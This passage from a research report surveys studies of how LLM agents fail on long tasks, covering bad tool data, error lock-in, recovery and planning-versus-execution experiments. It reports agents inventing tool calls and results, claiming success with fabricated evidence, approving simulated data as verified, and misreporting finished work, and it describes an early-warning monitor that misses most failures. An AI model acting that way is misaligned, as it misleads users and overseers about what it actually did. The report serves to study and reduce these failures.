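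Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise is linked more to the reasoning itself than to reinforcement learning in general. Their comparison suggests this, but the version that reasoned also learned the task much better. Its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached 0.28, so it may have moved further from the original model. Their test with an irrelevant tool also mixes two kinds of error. An agent that uses a calculator to answer a weather question has chosen the wrong tool, which is a planning error.

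Later results count against their claim that reducing these inventions unavoidably makes a model less useful. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of prompts that called for a capability it lacked, compared with 26.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out tool calls and results as if a shell or database had run, while Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. It also answered more factual questions correctly than Opus 4.6, so the gain in honesty did not come from reduced capability.

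### What happens when a tool returns bad data?

Sethi and colleagues forced an agent to call a tool that never returned a usable value. They ran this mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. On the 688 questions within the tool's stated purpose, 14.1% of replies either asserted a value without a warning or, rarely, refused for a false reason. The rate was zero when the tool reported its status as "error". When the status was "ok", the rate ranged from 3.5% for output cut off before the value to 45.3% for a value replaced by "[REDACTED]".

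Kaynar and colleagues used longer tasks, with real files, databases and a local web server. They introduced nine types of fault in 2,100 runs of four agents, and a language model compared the final answers with the known correct ones. In 17.3% of runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. DeepSeek-V4 did so least often (5.5%) and Llama-3.1-8B most often (25.9%). Among the faults, incomplete data led to such answers most often (38.3%). Agents that met a permission error usually reported that they couldn't get the data.

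Cut-off data was the least harmful silent fault in one experiment and the worst in the other, probably because of what remained after the cut. Sethi and colleagues cut the output before the requested value, so the agent had nothing to answer with. Kaynar and colleagues left a plausible set of rows. In one of their runs, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the sum of half the rows, when the correct figure was $48,750.

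By the procedure above, that answer isn't a fabrication. The agent correctly added up the rows in its input, but some rows were missing, and it made an observation error only if something showed that they were. Kaynar and colleagues' results support this reading. Their code-based checks did not reduce wrong answers on incomplete data (the rate was 40.7% with them), because a total computed from half the rows matches what the tool returned. Much of the 38.3% is therefore probably not fabrication in the sense used here.

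Another experiment makes it fairly clear that the content of a tool's response affects how often agents fabricate answers. Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave answers that the researchers labeled fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. The gap was small for Llama-3.1-8B, though (37% against 33%).

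Reasoning helped in their tests. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised the overall rate from 17.3% to 25.6% but barely changed the share of correct answers. Both this result and the apparently opposite finding by Yin and colleagues could hold. Thinking before acting may help an agent notice that a result looks incomplete, while training a model to reason may still make it more likely to act when it has no suitable tool. The two teams also tested different models and counted different errors.

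### False reports in ordinary work

These experiments break the tools on purpose, so their rates are a poor guide to how often agents make false claims in normal use. Anthropic has figures from its models' training tasks, which are closer to normal use. A classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes as ending in a report that contradicted what the model had done, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6 in the same environments. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are presumably higher.

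The card also gives scores for input hallucination and for false claims of completion, both lower for Mythos 5.1 than for earlier models. These scores are averages over simulated scenarios that Anthropic selected to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

### How reliably can readers tell the difference?

Judging the outcome of a run is much easier than judging how it came about. Kaynar and colleagues had two language models sort 216 runs into behaviours such as retry loops, drifting from the goal and fabrication. The models agreed on 67% of runs (kappa 0.58). When they judged only whether the final answer was correct, fabricated or an honest report of failure, they agreed on 94%.

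A judge also needs to know which tools the agent had. "I can't access account balances" is false only if the agent had a tool for account balances. In Sethi and colleagues' validation sample, the automatic judge marked ten refusals as unfaithful on questions that the tool was not designed to answer, and the human annotator confirmed none of them.

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to find the step where the error originated in 443 runs that ended in a plausible but incorrect answer. Human annotators initially agreed on the type of error in 81.9% of cases and on the step in 77.9%, but they were checking suggestions from language models, which may have increased their agreement. The best automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the right step in 41.1% of runs. On errors in tool use, the five commercial models averaged 11.6%, slightly above the 7.2%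 expected from random guessing.

That last figure comes from unusually hard runs, because Liu and colleagues had removed every run on which four language models agreed. Their tool-use category also consists of missing calls, wrong arguments, unnecessary calls and conflicts between parallel calls, most of which are planning or execution errors by the definitions here. They suggest that models struggle because they have to track the state of the environment, which text alone may not reveal. A model did notably better on only one subtype, conflicts between parallel calls, perhaps because these leave an explicit contradiction in the log. A missing call leaves no such contradiction, so a judge can find it only by knowing that the call should have been made.

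## How does an error become a failure, and what counts as bad recovery?

An agent can make an error and still finish its task. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in 71% of the successful runs studied, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Whether an error becomes a failure depends on what the agent does next and on whether its input shows that something is wrong.

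### Three points in a failed run

Zhao and colleagues studied coding agents that work in a computer terminal. They combined seven models with three harnesses and used tasks from Terminal-Bench, where automated tests of the final state decide whether the agent succeeded. This gave them 610 successful runs and 1,184 failed ones. In each failed run they marked three points:

- The decisive error is the error that determined the failure. The annotators chose it with hindsight, and it need not be the first error in the run. (Competing definitions of the responsible step exist.)
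- Lock-in is the step after which the agent never got back on track.
- The first visible sign is the first output that reveals a problem, such as an error message. It can come before or after lock-in.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and then two people read each failed run and decided every label themselves. They agreed closely on the three points (weighted kappa of at least 0.94), though seeing the same draft probably raised their agreement.

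Failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at step 12 and the first visible sign at step 16. The median gap between the error and lock-in was only one step, so there was usually less time for a repair than the five steps between their medians. About 39% of runs locked in immediately, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

In one run, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command meant to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and left the agent in the same folder, but the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it had settled on the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program Git could not store the files because the folder was "not a git repository".

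Lock-in describes what the agent did and doesn't show that recovery was impossible. After Git's message, the agent could presumably still have found the repository and moved the files into it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this by calling such errors only "empirically unrecoverable". All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones might recover later in a run.

Other models also show late symptoms. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failures of agents that operate desktop software, including some with newer models such as GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The median error took 17 steps to become visible. In 60% of the failures where the error became visible, the evidence first appeared at the final step.

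### What the first error usually is

Zhao and colleagues also sorted the decisive errors by cause. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the error but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. This share includes the 30.7% of all failed runs in which the agent acted on a false premise it had not checked, and the 14.9% in which it neglected a stated requirement. In another 32.8% of failed runs, the agent lacked the necessary knowledge or ability. The remaining 9.4% mostly involved obstacles in the environment.

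Only 8.8% of failed runs fall into the category closest to an execution error, in which the agent chose a reasonable strategy but failed to carry it out. The false premises are harder to classify. In one run, an agent using Gemini tried to create a shared folder with `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that the program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues count this as a false premise. Under the definitions used here, it is an observation error because the agent misread a message in its input.

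Early errors also dominate in Wang and colleagues' study of multi-agent systems. The study covers 95 failed runs of six systems. Of these, 88 come from the Who&When collection, in which teams of agents answer research questions. A separate instance of the language model Claude annotated each run by reading it in full and filling in a form with 38 fields. The researchers report checking only 11 runs by hand, those where Claude placed the error later than the collection's human labels did. The percentages are therefore less certain than those of Zhao and colleagues.

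The origin, where the wrong belief or choice entered the run, was a median of 18% of the way through. In the Who&When runs, it was the same step that humans had labelled as responsible in 40 cases, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. When it was earlier, the plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the agent acted on at the labelled step.

Of the failures, 42% began with a wrong decision made with adequate information, 26% with a fabrication, and 11% with a misread or dropped observation. The rest began in task descriptions, tools, the environment or handoffs between agents. The scheme has no separate category for execution errors, so the 42% isn't a clean measure of bad planning. The proportions also vary by system. In CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of experts, 39% of failures began with a fabrication, compared with 7% in Magentic-One.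 In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager passed on a garbled or substituted task, so the experts never saw the real question.

Symptoms did not reliably indicate these origins. The annotating model gave 44 runs the MAST label "incorrect verification", meaning that an agent had checked the work and wrongly approved it. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a corrupted handoff, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective task description. A better checker would have needed to examine different things in different runs, such as the source of a claimed fact or whether the team was working on the user's question.

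### Evidence that the agents did not use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the agent made the error. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, they had it in their input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway, so the evidence went unused in 88% of the runs that contained it. In one case, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

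An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or replanning. According to Wang and colleagues, none of these responses fully removed the false belief or other faulty state, although four removed part of it.

That result is less bad than it sounds, because the sample contains only failed runs and the annotator had to record the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure, which ruled out any error the agents had fully repaired. In most of the 11 runs where the origin came after the human-labelled step, the labelled step was a real error that the agents later corrected, and a different error caused the failure. The unused evidence is more informative, because the way runs were selected did not require agents to ignore it.

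### When is an unrepaired error a recovery failure?

An agent that leaves an error in place has not always failed to recover from it. It could have recovered only if three conditions held at some later step:

1. The error still affected the outcome.
2. The agent's input contained evidence of the error, or an ordinary check would have revealed it.
3. The agent had the tools, permissions and remaining steps to repair the damage.

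This standard excludes hindsight. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to errors in general, calling a step wrong only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time. In the website run, the agent received no sign of trouble between steps 3 and 22, although printing the current folder would have revealed the problem. The case for a recovery failure is much stronger from step 23, when Git's output identified the problem.

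The third condition matters for the 26 Who&When runs that ended when a content filter crashed the harness. Wang and colleagues found these by searching the text of all 184 runs, without relying on the annotating model. Some of those agents may already have been stuck beyond recovery, but the crash removed any chance to recover, so their failure to do so afterwards is not evidence against them.

### Not noticing, not acting and keeping the false belief

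The most basic way agents fail to recover is by not noticing the error. Rahman and colleagues analysed 2,518 runs in software repair, terminal work and bioinformatics, and found that agents never noticed their first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that contained one. When agents did notice, an error message had usually alerted them. They caught the mistake without an error message in only about one run in seven.

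In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice when a tool fails partway through a task. The six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs where the tool had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. Adding a line to the prompt asking the agent to check every result made no measurable difference in the two models that received it.

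Other agents notice the error but do not fully correct it. Hu and colleagues had agents resume their own failed runs at points up to 25 steps after the error, without telling them of the error. The agents recognised a problem in at most 44% of runs, depending on the model and the starting point. Averaged across the six agents, runs in which the agent noticed a problem succeeded only slightly more often than the others (15.6% versus 12.2%). Agents often identified the problem but corrected only some of the affected files or records, or none of them.

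Waiting longer can make an error easier to notice but harder to repair. When Claude Opus 4.8 took over 25 steps after the error instead of 20, it noticed a problem more often (27.3% against 18.8%), but its success rate fell from 7.7% to zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences had become more visible while the screenshot of the original mistake had dropped out of the agent's context. There were fewer test cases at later starting points, so these figures are noisy.

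An agent may also change its plan but keep the belief that caused the trouble. Wang and colleagues describe this as the typical failed response in their sample. Magentic-One's coordinating agent has a built-in check for loops, which often worked, but the new plan changed only the next action, and the loop came back in another form. Frequent retries and revised plans in a log can therefore be mistaken for good recovery. Kraishan found that reasoning models changed their next action after a fault 10.4 percentage points more often than comparable models without extended reasoning, but they detected the fault 9.3 points less often and recovered no more often.

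Zhao and colleagues measured what terminal agents mostly did after lock-in:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
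| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents wasted the most steps when they detected that something had gone wrong but misidentified the cause and tried to fix the wrong problem.

Fabrication appears at some point in 26% of the failed runs, and 84% of it began at or after lock-in. Wang and colleagues also report 26%, but they count only fabrications that started the failure. In the terminal runs, fabrication mostly hid a failure that had already happened.

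Recovery attempts can also do damage. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) continued runs from the same state with and without giving the agent a fresh observation. The observation rescued some runs but caused others to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. An agent that notices something odd and carries on is therefore not always wrong, since it may have no response that is likely to help.

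### Why going back is often not enough

One way to recover from an error is to save the agent's state regularly and return to an earlier copy. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error began would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would still have had the fault and would probably have gone wrong again. The remaining four runs involved faulty information that other agents already shared.

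Actions that a restore cannot undo, such as renaming an account on a company server, had almost no effect on this estimate. In 92 of the runs, no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system. Restoring the agent's own state would presumably be enough even less often for agents that send messages or make payments.

The estimate comes from reading logs, and nobody restored these agents to an earlier state and reran them. Language models often choose differently when given the same input twice, so some of the 56 runs might have gone better on a second attempt. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) restarted a desktop agent from earlier states on tasks it had failed. Restarting partway through a run worked better than starting over, especially when the agent had only a few attempts. They also found that agents rarely returned to an earlier state unless told to.

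Saved states also do not indicate when to use them. The annotating model judged that checkpoints would have both detected the error and reached the affected state in only one run.

### Could an outside check have caught the error?

According to the same annotations, a separate judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 74% of runs. Setting the task's goals and limits in writing at the start could have helped in 67%, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting on them could have helped in 43%. When choosing the single most direct remedy, Claude most often picked a rule that every stored fact must have a recorded source, mainly because this would have blocked fabrications. These are again judgements about what might have happened, and Wang and colleagues tested none of these checks.

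Zhao and colleagues tested an early-warning monitor, with much less encouraging results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the first part of a run and judged whether lock-in had already happened. The test used 2,659 partial logs from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but even the better version detected only 28.8% of the cases it should have. It was also late, flagging only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

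The monitor did worse, detecting 18.2% of cases, when it received the task's name without its requirements. Adding the requirements made little difference for obstacles in the environment, which usually cause visible trouble. It raised detection of neglected requirements from 3% to 22%, since the log of an agent that competently builds the wrong thing looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the user asked for.

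### Does the blame belong to the first error or the failed recovery?

One argument for blaming the first error is that many later errors result from it. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled step by step, a software-repair agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For terminal agents, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Harder tasks may account for some of this, since they produce more errors throughout. But only 35% of faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, were fresh errors, so blaming the last error would often mean blaming a symptom. In the 39% of failed terminal runs where lock-in was immediate, the agent also had no observed chance to recover.

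One reason to blame failures on bad recovery is that successful agents make errors too. Zhao and colleagues found signs of error in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one of these signs in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. The comparison somewhat favors successful runs, because it counts only responses before lock-in. A successful run has no lock-in, so its agent had more time to respond. But the gap is large, and the extra time is unlikely to explain all of it.

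A simple model from Wang and colleagues shows how much recovery could matter. At each step, a sound run acquires an error with probability *q*, and a run with an error recovers with probability *r* or fails permanently with probability *b*. An error therefore eventually becomes a failure with probability *b*/(*b* + *r*). With *q* = 0.03, *b* = 0.05 and no recovery, every error is eventually fatal and about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. Raising *r* to 0.25 makes one error in six fatal, and about 60% of runs survive. These numbers are illustrative, and making errors six times rarer with no recovery would raise survival by about as much, so the model does not favour recovery over prevention.

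Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where problems built up gradually. The environment also affects whether an error becomes a failure. In their study, software-repair agents overlooked most of their mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests exposed the errors. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to poorer feedback.

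It seems best to record the first error and the failed recovery separately, and to judge how much each explains by when the evidence appeared and what the agent could still do. In the website run, the agent saw no sign of trouble for 21 steps after its mistake, so the unchecked assumption at step 2 explains most of the failure. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner", by contrast, could have written to the real Alex at any point in its 81 turns of waiting, so the failed recovery better explains the user's missing repository. Even if Alex had answered, though, the agent would still be to blame for the renamed account.

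## Can experiments separate planning from execution?

Labelling a log always means inferring what the agent intended. An experiment can avoid some of that inference by replacing part of the agent. If researchers give an agent a correct plan and it still fails, they can't blame its planning. If they have something reliable carry out the agent's plan and the task still fails, the fault is probably in the plan. The change in the success rate shows how much the replaced part was lowering it.

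In these experiments, "execution" has a broader meaning than in the definitions above. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. If an agent has a correct plan but fails because it passes a wrong argument, misreads an observation or invents a result, the failure counts as an execution error.

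### Handing the model its plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −5, a model given "apple" in the first turn and "river" in the second should reply 12 and then 7. The words serve as the plan because they determine which number to look up next, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge needed.

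The main test used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and answered without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, although the task needs no knowledge that the smaller ones lack.

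Some decline is inevitable, because every extra turn is another chance to make a mistake. But accuracy on individual turns fell too. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tests two explanations for why a model's accuracy falls over a long task: the growing length of the conversation, and the model's own earlier errors in it. The paper separates the two by editing the chat history to contain wrong answers at a chosen rate. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as more errors were inserted, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters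 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made these models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that the models start each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context.

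Reasoning also let models handle far more words in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up the numbers for 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could do so for 432, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed beyond six. These figures may not apply to other long tasks, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, whereas many steps in real tasks depend on the result of the previous step.

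### From step accuracy to task length

A short formula links accuracy on one step to the length of task that a model can finish. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened earlier, and a single error ruins the run. The chance of *t* correct steps in a row is then *p*ᵗ. The length *H* at which this chance has dropped to a chosen success rate *s* satisfies *p*ᴴ = *s*. Taking logarithms gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

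*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

At a step accuracy of 0.99, a model can complete a task of about 69 steps (−0.693 / −0.01005) half the time. At 0.995, it can complete about 138 steps at the same success rate. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that this half-point improvement looks negligible on a test of single steps, even though it doubles the length of task the model can complete.

The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects itself. Real agents violate both assumptions, because self-conditioning makes errors cluster and agents often recover from their mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore call independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. They cite a simulated vending business in which most runs by capable models went well and a few collapsed completely, whereas the formula predicts a smooth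 decline.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose a version in which the error rate rises steadily with each step, by 0.1 percentage points for GPT-4o. With a starting error rate of 1%, their formula predicts that the chance of having made no errors falls to 50% after about 28 steps, compared with 69 if the rate stayed constant. They fitted the slope to puzzles in which the model had to find the moves as well as track them, so it doesn't measure execution alone.

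### Later tests of execution

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, gave the open model gpt-oss-120b a much longer procedure. The model had to compute an MD5 hash, a fixed-length code derived from a text, by making 196 tool calls in a prescribed order and carrying four numbers from each call to the next. With one provider, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs produced no answer. Counting all of these as failures would reduce the success rate to 20%, though some were aborted development runs.

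Some of the failures were clearly execution errors. The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round, and seven long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47. Pai and Xian also had a second model do the arithmetic that the tools had been doing. Correcting all of the second model's mistakes did not fix runs in which the first model had passed on a wrong number.

Success collapsed when the model's earlier reasoning was removed from its context. This seems to conflict with the suggestion that dropping old reasoning protects a model from its past errors. Perhaps the model needs its reasoning as working notes in a procedure this intricate, but not when keeping a running total.

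"Execution" may cover several abilities that fail separately. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 ledger records, keeping a count, adding two numbers and flagging duplicates. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, but errors in spotting duplicates became about six times as frequent after step 200. Adding irrelevant text before each record made the count fail in all 20 runs but had little or no effect on the addition. When Serval added 10 to the count once, the model continued from the wrong number in every run. Repeated reminders of the correct count corrected it within two steps.

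Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On scenes with 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (running in Claude Code) scored roughly a fifth of what they scored on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score fell less when it ran in Codex, so the harness also matters. But longer scenes may also be harder to plan, so grouping scores by length can't separate planning errors from execution errors.

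### Supplying plans for realistic tasks

Adding a plan to a prompt also adds text, which can affect an agent regardless of its content. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) controlled for this in simulated retail service. Some agents received a plan written for the task, and others received the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policy. The real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4), mostly on the more complex tasks.

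An agent may ignore the plan it receives, so bad planning may have lost these agents more than seven points. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software. Its standard plan is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. The standard plan improved results, and repeating it every five steps improved them further, but a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Even sensible additions to the early stages could worsen results if they did not fit how the model usually worked.

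Getting an agent to follow a plan at the start may not make it much more likely to succeed. In one set of airline tasks in *The Default Trap* (2026), supplied plans completely controlled which information a Gemini model looked up first. The model succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks without a plan, 30.8% with one plan, and 33.3% with another.

Replacing the planner gives a cleaner comparison. *Alpha* (2026) tested an object-handling robot with either a language model or a script as its planner. In 60 matched pairs of trials, some with physical or perceptual faults, both planners succeeded in the same 33 and failed in the same 27. A better planner than the script might have succeeded in some of the failed pairs. The script's overall success rate was higher (64% against 44%) only because of 15 further pairs in which the experimenters corrupted the planner's output.

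### Testing the plan without the agent's execution

The opposite experiment needs a reliable executor, which could be a person, a script or a simulation. In SeeAct, a web-agent study from 2024, people carried out the actions the model described in words, so the model could not fail by describing the right action and then selecting the wrong button. *GAVEL* (2026), which tests planning for household-style tasks, first ran every reference plan through its executor to confirm the task was possible.

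*Agent Planning Benchmark* leaves out execution and has a language model judge the plan. Its 4,209 cases cover 22 domains. In 1,109 of them, the model being tested must write a complete plan and list every tool call before getting any results. In another 900, it is given a partly finished run and chooses the next one to three actions. The remaining cases add irrelevant tools, break a tool that the model needs, or make the task impossible.

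The judge decides whether the plan is sound, executable and complete, grades its quality from 0 to 1, and marks any of six errors:

- misunderstanding the goal
- stopping too early or leaving out part of the task
- violating a constraint
- faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite
- misunderstanding what a tool does
- inventing facts or results

A plan can differ from the reference and still pass if it would work. Under this report's definitions, the last category is fabrication, not a planning failure, so the benchmark's definition of planning failure is somewhat broader than the one used here.

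The 12 models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 wrote correct full plans most often (74.5%), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (71.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (64.1%), while GPT-4o scored 19.5%. Every model did better at choosing the next actions, and GPT-4o scored 57.6% on that task. Violated constraints were the most common error in full plans for 11 of the 12 models, and faulty logic was the most common error in next-action choices for all of them. Irrelevant tools reduced GPT-5's score on full plans from 77.3% to 55.4% on the cases used for that test. Models were also poor at recognising impossible tasks. For example, when a necessary tool had been removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 16% of the time.

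The researchers had three models write plans for 400 tasks in two simulated environments, revise them after a critique based on the benchmark's categories, and execute both versions. Revision improved the execution scores in every case, but by much less than it improved the plan scores. GPT-4o's share of correct plans on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, rose from 35% to 65.5%, while its average reward rose from 0.56 to 0.63. Revising plans to satisfy the benchmark's criteria may have inflated the plan scores, and the agents may also have been unable to carry out the better plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found an even weaker link between judged plan quality and success, with a correlation of at most 0.18 in absolute value.

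### Changing both parts

Testing different planners with different executors shows how the two interact. An early example is the web agent of Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act*. One copy of Llama 3.3 70B wrote the plan and another turned it into clicks and typing. These are some of the success rates on 165 web tasks:

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
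| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained, plan fixed at the start | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained, plan revised after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |

An untrained planner helped the untrained executor, but the trained executor did better without one. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the executors in the first row had learned to work without plans. In the next two rows, which are more comparable, training the planner added 15.4 points with the untrained executor and 20.0 with the trained one, so the value of a better plan depended on the executor.

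Erdogan and colleagues suggest that plan quality may be the bottleneck. Their results fit this, but they trained the planner on about 15,000 synthetic plans and gave the executor only 923 synthetic runs on top of the ordinary training data. A large gain from the planner may therefore partly reflect how much they improved it. *PEAR* (2025) offers some independent support. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, success stayed at about 30% even when the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced it as executor.

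### Why the gains do not add up

Suppose researchers test an agent on 100 tasks, with invented results as follows:

| | Agent's own execution | Good executor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own plan | 40% | 50% |
| Good plan | 70% | 90% |

A good plan alone adds 30 points and a good executor alone adds 10. If the gains were additive, the two together would reach 80%, but they reach 90%.

Planning's share of the 50-point improvement depends on whether the researchers improve the plan or the executor first. If they start with the plan, the better plan adds 30 points and the better executor adds the remaining 20, so planning accounts for 60% of the improvement. If they start with the executor, the better executor adds 10 points and the better plan adds 40, so planning accounts for 80%. Averaging the two gives 70%, but that is only a convention and doesn't describe any particular set of failures.

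Assume that each task gives the same result every time and that a better component never turns success into failure. Of the 60 failed tasks, 30 might have needed only a better plan, 10 only a better executor, and 10 both, while the other 10 would have failed regardless. The 10 that needed both can't be attributed to planning alone or execution alone.

The table could also fit a different breakdown, in which 25 tasks needed the plan, 5 needed the executor, 5 could have been saved by either, 15 needed both and 10 failed regardless. The four success rates are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to divide the failures into a planning share and an execution share. They are still useful for deciding what to improve. A team that can make only one improvement would gain more from better plans, perhaps by training only the planner.

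### What the substitutions change by accident

An experiment that fixes the plan in advance prevents the agent from replanning, so it may count a run as an execution failure when the agent only needed a new plan. In Plan-and-Act, revising the plan after every action raised success with the trained executor by 10.3 points. Supplying a new expert plan after every action creates the opposite problem, because the expert also repairs the agent's mistakes.

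A plan can also be correct but impossible for the executor to carry out. If the plan is to read a total from a scanned invoice and the executor cannot read images, the experiment would record an execution failure, although a planner that knew about this limitation could have requested a text version. Whether a plan is good therefore depends partly on the executor. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of web agents, plans written in ordinary prose generally worked well when GPT-4.1 mini executed them, while pseudocode gave one of the best results when Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and executed the plans.

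A reliable executor can also distort the result by correcting a bad plan without anyone noticing. For example, a person clicking on the agent's behalf will probably log in first, even if the plan omits that step. A simulator can be stricter. *OrchBench* (2026), which simulates plans for teams of agents, deducts points when a plan omits a necessary handoff between agents.

These experiments measure success rates over many tasks. If a good plan raises success from 40% to 70%, half of the failures disappear, but the rates don't show which step was faulty in any one run. To test a suspected step, researchers have to return to that run and change what the agent did at that step.

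## What makes one step the cause of a failure?

Failure attribution usually means naming a single step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the standard task as finding the earliest step whose error ultimately made the run fail. But a long run can contain dozens of errors, and researchers use at least four rules for deciding which to blame, so two people can agree on everything that happened in a log and still name different steps.

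### Four definitions

The best-known rule picks the decisive step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write *Z*(τ) = 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. They then imagine replacing a mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, leaving all earlier steps as they were. If τ(*t*) is the resulting run, the decisive step is

*t\** = min { *t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ(*t*)) = 0 }.

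In words, it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

The result depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this repairs every later error as well. The first mistake in any feasible task would then be decisive, even if it were harmless, because correcting it would leave a run with no mistakes, which is bound to succeed. On another reading, the real agent continues from the corrected step. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but the agent might succeed in one continuation and fail in the next, so *Z*(τ(*t*)) would have a probability rather than a fixed value.

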